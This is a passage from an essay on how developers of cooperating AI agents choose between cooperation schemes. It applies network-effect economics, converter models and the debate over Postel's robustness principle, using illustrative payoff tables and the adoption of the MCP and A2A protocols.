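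Expectations can also hold back a better product. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that firms unsure of one another's preferences can stay with an inferior standard even when all of them would rather switch. Their 1986 paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility*, covers switches that have to happen gradually. The first to move bear most of the temporary incompatibility, which can produce "excess inertia". But newcomers may also adopt the new standard too readily, stranding the users of the old one.

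### When some agents support both schemes

A cooperation scheme has a strong network effect because an agent gains nothing from a scheme that no counterpart shares. But software can often support two schemes at once. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) calls this *multi-homing* and gives the example of shops that accept several kinds of payment card.

Suppose a share a of agents support only scheme A, a share b support only scheme B, and the rest support both. Cooperation adds 2 to an agent's payoff, and supporting the second scheme costs an extra 0.4 per encounter. (The numbers are again invented, and both schemes are assumed to divide the gains equally.) An agent that supports only A can cooperate with everyone except the B-only agents, so the average gains are:

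| Agent supports | Average gain | At a = b = 0.2 | At a = 0.25, b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 2(1 − b) | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Only B | 2(1 − a) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

All three groups earn the same when a and b are both 0.2 and the other 60% of agents support both schemes. If designs that earn more become more common, the population returns to this balance when a and b change equally but moves away from it when they differ. For example, if a and b both rise to 0.3, single-scheme agents earn 1.4 while agents that support both earn 1.6, so single-scheme agents become rarer and the population moves back. In the last column, where A is slightly ahead, A-only agents earn the most and B-only agents the least, so A's lead grows. Any difference between a and b, however small, ends with one scheme taking over.

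Which scheme developers adopt depends on the agents that support only one. A-only agents earn 2(a − b) more than B-only agents, where a and b are the two groups' shares of the population, so whichever group is larger at the start stays larger. Agents that support both schemes affect only how fast the lead grows. If they make up 60% of the population, the gap between a and b is 40% of what it would be if they had split between A-only and B-only in the same proportions as the other agents, so the lead grows more slowly.

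We can calculate how much more slowly by assuming that each group's share grows or shrinks each round in proportion to its total payoff, which is its gain plus the 1 that agents get from mutual defection. In both cases below, single-scheme agents start split 60 to 40 in favour of A.

| | No agent supports both | 60% support both at first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting shares (only A, only B, both) | 60%, 40%, 0% | 24%, 16%, 60% |
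| Average gain of B-only agents at the start | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Average gain of all agents at the start | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| Rounds until B-only agents fall below 1% | 7 | 18 |
| Rounds until A-only agents exceed 90% | 5 | 30 |

Dual support nearly doubles what B-only agents earn at the start of the transition, but the population takes six times as long to settle on A. The population with dual support has the higher cumulative earnings for the first eleven rounds. It is behind from the twelfth on, because the population without dual support has by then finished its transition and gains almost 2 per encounter. Dual support is therefore worth more to a developer whose agents will be in use for only a few rounds than to one who is building for decades.

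The delay matters less when supporting a second scheme reduces an agent's payoff only slightly. If the reduction is k instead of 0.4, each single-scheme group contains a fraction k/2 of the agents at the balance. At k = 0.04, that is 2% in each group, with the other 96% supporting both schemes. The population may then take a very long time to settle on one scheme, but an agent that supports both gets at most 0.04 less than it would in a population with one scheme.

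The model assumes that one program can support both schemes, which is impossible if each scheme requires an exact match to a different text. It also leaves out mimics, which would appear once a scheme became popular enough to be worth attacking.

### Converters can keep an inferior scheme in place

Dual support is a kind of *converter*, something that makes incompatible products work together, such as a plug adapter or a program that reads a rival's files. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that the availability of converters can leave a market with less compatibility than it would have had without them. Converters let people keep the product they prefer without losing access to the others, so people have less reason to agree on a standard.

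The two-scheme model shows a similar effect when someone invents a better scheme. Suppose every agent supports A, which adds 2 when both agents support it, and the new scheme, N, adds 2.5. If no agent can support both schemes, the first to switch to N loses the 2 and gains nothing. Once a share n has switched, N agents gain 2.5n on average and A agents gain 2(1 − n), so an agent gains more by switching when n exceeds 44%.

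If agents can support both schemes, the first adopter loses only the 0.4 that supporting a second scheme takes, because it still cooperates with everyone through A. When a share n has adopted, an adopter gains 1.6 + 0.5n, which exceeds the A-only agents' 2 only once n passes 80%. The early losses are much smaller, but almost twice the share of agents must adopt before the change sustains itself. Because adopters still support A, A-only agents never lose a partner and have no reason to switch before that point.

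Who supplies the converter also matters. In the 1992 model, the users of the less common technology always do. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process to a New Incompatible Technology* (Choi, 1993) studies a transition in which new users keep arriving and all choose the new technology, while the old users keep what they have. A two-way converter benefits both sides, so each would rather have the other buy it. If there are few old users, they eventually buy converters, but they wait twice as long as would be best for everyone because they ignore the benefit to the new users. If there are many old users, each new user buys a converter on arrival, even after new users outnumber old ones, and the old users never have to buy any.

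Dual support also tempts developers to free-ride. At the two-scheme model's equilibrium, an A-only agent that adds B earns no more than before, but the B-only agents gain a partner. Each such change raises their combined payoffs by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, none of which goes to the developer of the agent that changed. If the population had to stay evenly divided between the schemes, the average gain would be highest, at 1.64, with 80% of agents supporting both, compared with 60% at equilibrium. Developers therefore provide too little dual support if the population will stay divided, and possibly too much if it could unite.

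Other models differ on how much harm converters do. In *Modeling the Dynamics of Network Technology Adoption and the Role of Converters* (2010), converters can reduce the total number of users of both technologies and can keep the market from ever settling, which never happened in the model without them. In *Adoption of network technologies in the presence of converters* (Seifert and Vare, 2009), a converter may speed up, delay or reverse one technology's victory. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* is more favourable to converters. Unless network effects are very large, firms in its model agree to sell converters cheaply to everyone, and society is sometimes better off. These are all theoretical models of buyers and firms. If one cooperation scheme is clearly better than another, developers who add it should plan when to drop the old one. If the schemes are equally good, adding a second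 test that is easy to run does little harm.

### Should a recognizer forgive mistakes?

Developers can also let a recognizer accept counterparts that follow a supported scheme imperfectly. Internet engineers have argued for decades about whether programs should be similarly tolerant. In 1980, Jon Postel wrote in his specification of the Internet Protocol that programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This advice became known as the *robustness principle*, or Postel's law.

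*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) notes that, in the sentence just before his advice, Postel acknowledged that people may interpret the specification differently. His advice was a way to keep programs communicating despite an imperfect specification. Eric Allman likewise writes in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* that its purpose was to make as many network programs as possible work together.

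Thomson and Schinazi, writing for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, object to software silently accepting input that the specification doesn't allow, though they agree that software should survive faults and attacks. If existing programs accept a mistake, the developer who made it never finds out, and other programs come to depend on it. Later developers then have to accept the mistake too, and it becomes part of the standard in practice. In one of their examples, some widely used servers for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, closed the connection whenever a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. The specification allowed such messages, but client developers had to learn about the bug and make sure their messages ended with something else.

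Thomson and Schinazi conclude from watching real protocols that two situations are stable. If most programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its developer fixes it. If most are tolerant, faulty programs succeed and every new program has to tolerate them.

A population of strict agents and correct implementations can sustain itself, and so can one of tolerant agents and faulty implementations. Suppose that correcting a faulty implementation reduces its developer's payoff by the equivalent of 0.3 per encounter, and that strict agents refuse to cooperate with faulty ones. A faulty agent loses 2 whenever it meets a strict agent, so correcting it is worthwhile if more than 15% of agents are strict. Suppose also that the extra code for tolerating faults reduces the payoff by 0.05. Being strict is then worthwhile only if fewer than 2.5% of agents are faulty. A lone strict agent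 in the tolerant population would lose partners without giving other developers enough reason to correct their implementations. Thomson and Schinazi similarly argue that strictness in protocols works only if newcomers are likely to encounter it.

Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, focus on security more than entrenched faults. They blame misreadings of the principle for much of the internet's insecurity, but say they don't mean to attack the principle itself. A program has to separate valid input from malicious input, which they treat as recognizing a formal language, the set of all messages the program should accept. A small, predictable program can do this for simple languages. Beyond a certain level of complexity, the problem is undecidable, so no program can get every case right, however much it is tested. As a "patch", they tell developers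 to be "definite about what you accept", to generate the recognizer from an exact grammar, and to keep message formats simple enough for this to work.

A counterpart's source code is about as complex as input can be, and no program can decide whether arbitrary code will cooperate. Applied here, the patch would be a reason to have counterparts send proofs in a fixed format, and a reason not to use a recognizer that guesses the intended meaning of malformed proofs.

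There is also a good case for tolerance. Thomson and Schinazi concede that it suits the early life of a system, when developers learn more from getting something into use than from perfecting its specification. Their own advice depends on software being updated, but some deployed software can't be, and the only way to keep working with it is to tolerate its faults. Strictness can also split a community into groups that no longer work together, which may do more harm than the faults. The board's approval of the document was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice applies in every situation. Allman looks for a middle ground. Sassaman and colleagues agree with him that the principle needs balance, but they think only protocols with simple messages can achieve it.

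Much of the disagreement disappears once the specification states how to handle variations. BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, originally required a program to drop the whole connection after receiving a malformed update. Many programs ignored this and treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A later specification made the practice official and gave exact rules for each kind of error. The developer of a recognizer can similarly set a definite rule that others can build for, such as accepting any ε up to 0.05 as part of a published scheme. If the recognizer instead accepts whatever value seems close enough, other developers have to guess what will be accepted, and a mimic has room to experiment.

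Supporting a second documented scheme is also different from tolerating faults in the first. Thomson and Schinazi make the same distinction for protocol extensions, which people sometimes mistake for applications of the robustness principle. Their criticism therefore applies to vague recognizers, not to ones that are merely broad.

### How agent protocols spread in 2025 and 2026

Few agents outside experiments and contests use cooperation schemes, so these schemes have no comparable history of adoption. The closest recent case is the spread of protocols that connect AI agents to software and to each other.

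The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. On December 9, 2025, Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. By then, according to *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025), developers were downloading its software kits more than 97 million times a month, about 10,000 servers were active, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists two other founding projects, goose from the payments company Block and AGENTS.md from OpenAI.

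Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created, lets agents from different companies find each other, delegate tasks and exchange work. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2025, saying neutral governance would keep it independent of any one vendor. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organizations backed it in its first year. On August 17, 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

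The foundation grew quickly. It added 97 members in February 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and another 43 in May, according to a second announcement. Kelly (2026), in *A2A Joins AAIF*, cites Axios figures of fewer than 40 members at launch and more than 250 by August.

The same organization now hosts MCP and A2A, but they remain separate protocols. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), MCP links applications to tools and data, and A2A links independent agents. An agent can use both, so their coexistence is weak evidence of what would happen to two rival schemes for the same purpose.

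A new version of a protocol can split its users for a while, even if the protocol has no serious rival. Both projects have had to manage such a transition. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* warns developers that version 1.0 changed the message format. For example, the status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", so software written for one version can misread the other. A company that updates its agents gradually needs some that can read both formats, which is another case of dual support. MCP's specification of July 28, 2026 also breaks with earlier versions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*.

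Neither protocol establishes cooperation based on source code. They carry messages, and an agent can send valid messages and then defect. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* presents it as an advantage that organizations can connect their agents without sharing internal implementations, but a proof-based or simulating counterpart would need to see those implementations. A2A agents can also present a signed card that describes them. The signature helps show who issued the card, but not what the agent's code will do.

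A developer therefore shouldn't turn these adoption figures into a prior over cooperation schemes. Counts of downloads and member organizations don't even measure what share of encounters use each protocol. But the protocols could make a scheme easier to introduce. Agents that already exchange messages could use the same channel to send source code or proofs and to announce which schemes they support. Each agent would still need some guarantee that its counterpart runs the code it sent.

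### Developers who can move the population

Farrell and Simcoe describe four routes to compatibility: rivals compete in the market, a committee negotiates, someone powerful imposes a standard, or users rely on converters and multi-homing. They caution that there is little systematic evidence on which works best. MCP and A2A each took a mixed route, with one company launching the protocol and later handing it to a committee. Handing over a protocol can help a company win users, who may otherwise fear that it will change the terms once they depend on it. Xerox had done the same with Ethernet, the standard for wired local networks.

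Some members of the committee have more influence than others. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists eight founding "platinum" members, each paying $350,000, including Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. When companies this large add a scheme to their agents, they change the mix of agents that every other developer's agents meet.

A small developer can take the population as given and apply the marginal rule, using the shares expected over the agent's working life instead of today's. In the earlier transition with 60% dual support, an agent that supported only B would at first earn 0.08 less than one that supported both, but the difference would grow as A spread.

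The marginal rule can be wrong for a large developer. Suppose one developer runs 30% of all agents, and its agents support both schemes, A and B. Other developers' agents make up the remaining 70%: 25% support only A, 25% support only B, and 20% support both. Supporting both earns 1.6 and supporting only A earns 1.5, so under the marginal rule every developer should support both. This is right for a small developer, because dropping B would lose it 0.1 and change nothing else.

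If the large developer drops B from all its agents, it also loses 0.1 at first. But B-only agents now gain 0.9 instead of 1.5, and other developers start to abandon that design. Under the same rule for how designs spread as before, with the large developer's agents fixed, its average gain develops as follows:

| | Keeps both | Round 1 after dropping B | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Once everyone supports A |
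|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.76 | 2.00 |

By the fourth round the developer has made up its losses. Everyone eventually gains from having a single scheme, but the developers of B-only agents, who had no say in the transition, bear most of its burden.

The plan works only if no other developer responds by dropping a scheme too. Suppose two developers each run 30% of agents and the remaining 40% support both schemes. If one drops B and the other drops A, each earns 1.4, less than the 1.6 they would get from supporting both. Each might still hold out, hoping the other will give in, especially if its own scheme offers it better terms. Farrell and Simcoe describe ways to resolve such a standoff. A committee reaches agreement more often than a market battle does, but takes longer. In one of their models, a neutral party with the power to break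 deadlocks often improves on the committee alone, even if it knows little about which option is better.

A powerful company can impose a standard quickly, but it may not choose the best one, and it may prefer that nobody else can connect. Farrell and Saloner found that the only supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly. Farrell and Simcoe describe how Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo games, which Nintendo blocked by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip. Exact matching would let a dominant agent developer do much the same without a lawsuit, because rivals could make their agents compatible only by running the same program.

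A large developer's mistakes spread along with its choices. The makers of web clients had to work around the TLS bug because so many servers had it, and every other agent would similarly have to accommodate a fault in a dominant recognizer. Thomson and Schinazi argue that, for this reason, developers of early implementations have a stronger duty to follow the specification closely. A large developer can meet part of this duty by publishing the exact test its agents use and announcing changes before making them.

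Large developers also have more trouble learning from their own records. If a developer with 0.1% of the market rarely meets users of scheme B, then B is probably rare, but a developer with 30% may rarely meet them because its own refusal to support B has discouraged others from adopting it. Supporting B in a random 5% of encounters is a good test for a small developer. For a large one, it would show which agents already use B, but not how many developers would adopt B if the company supported it everywhere, because occasional support gives them much less reason to add it.
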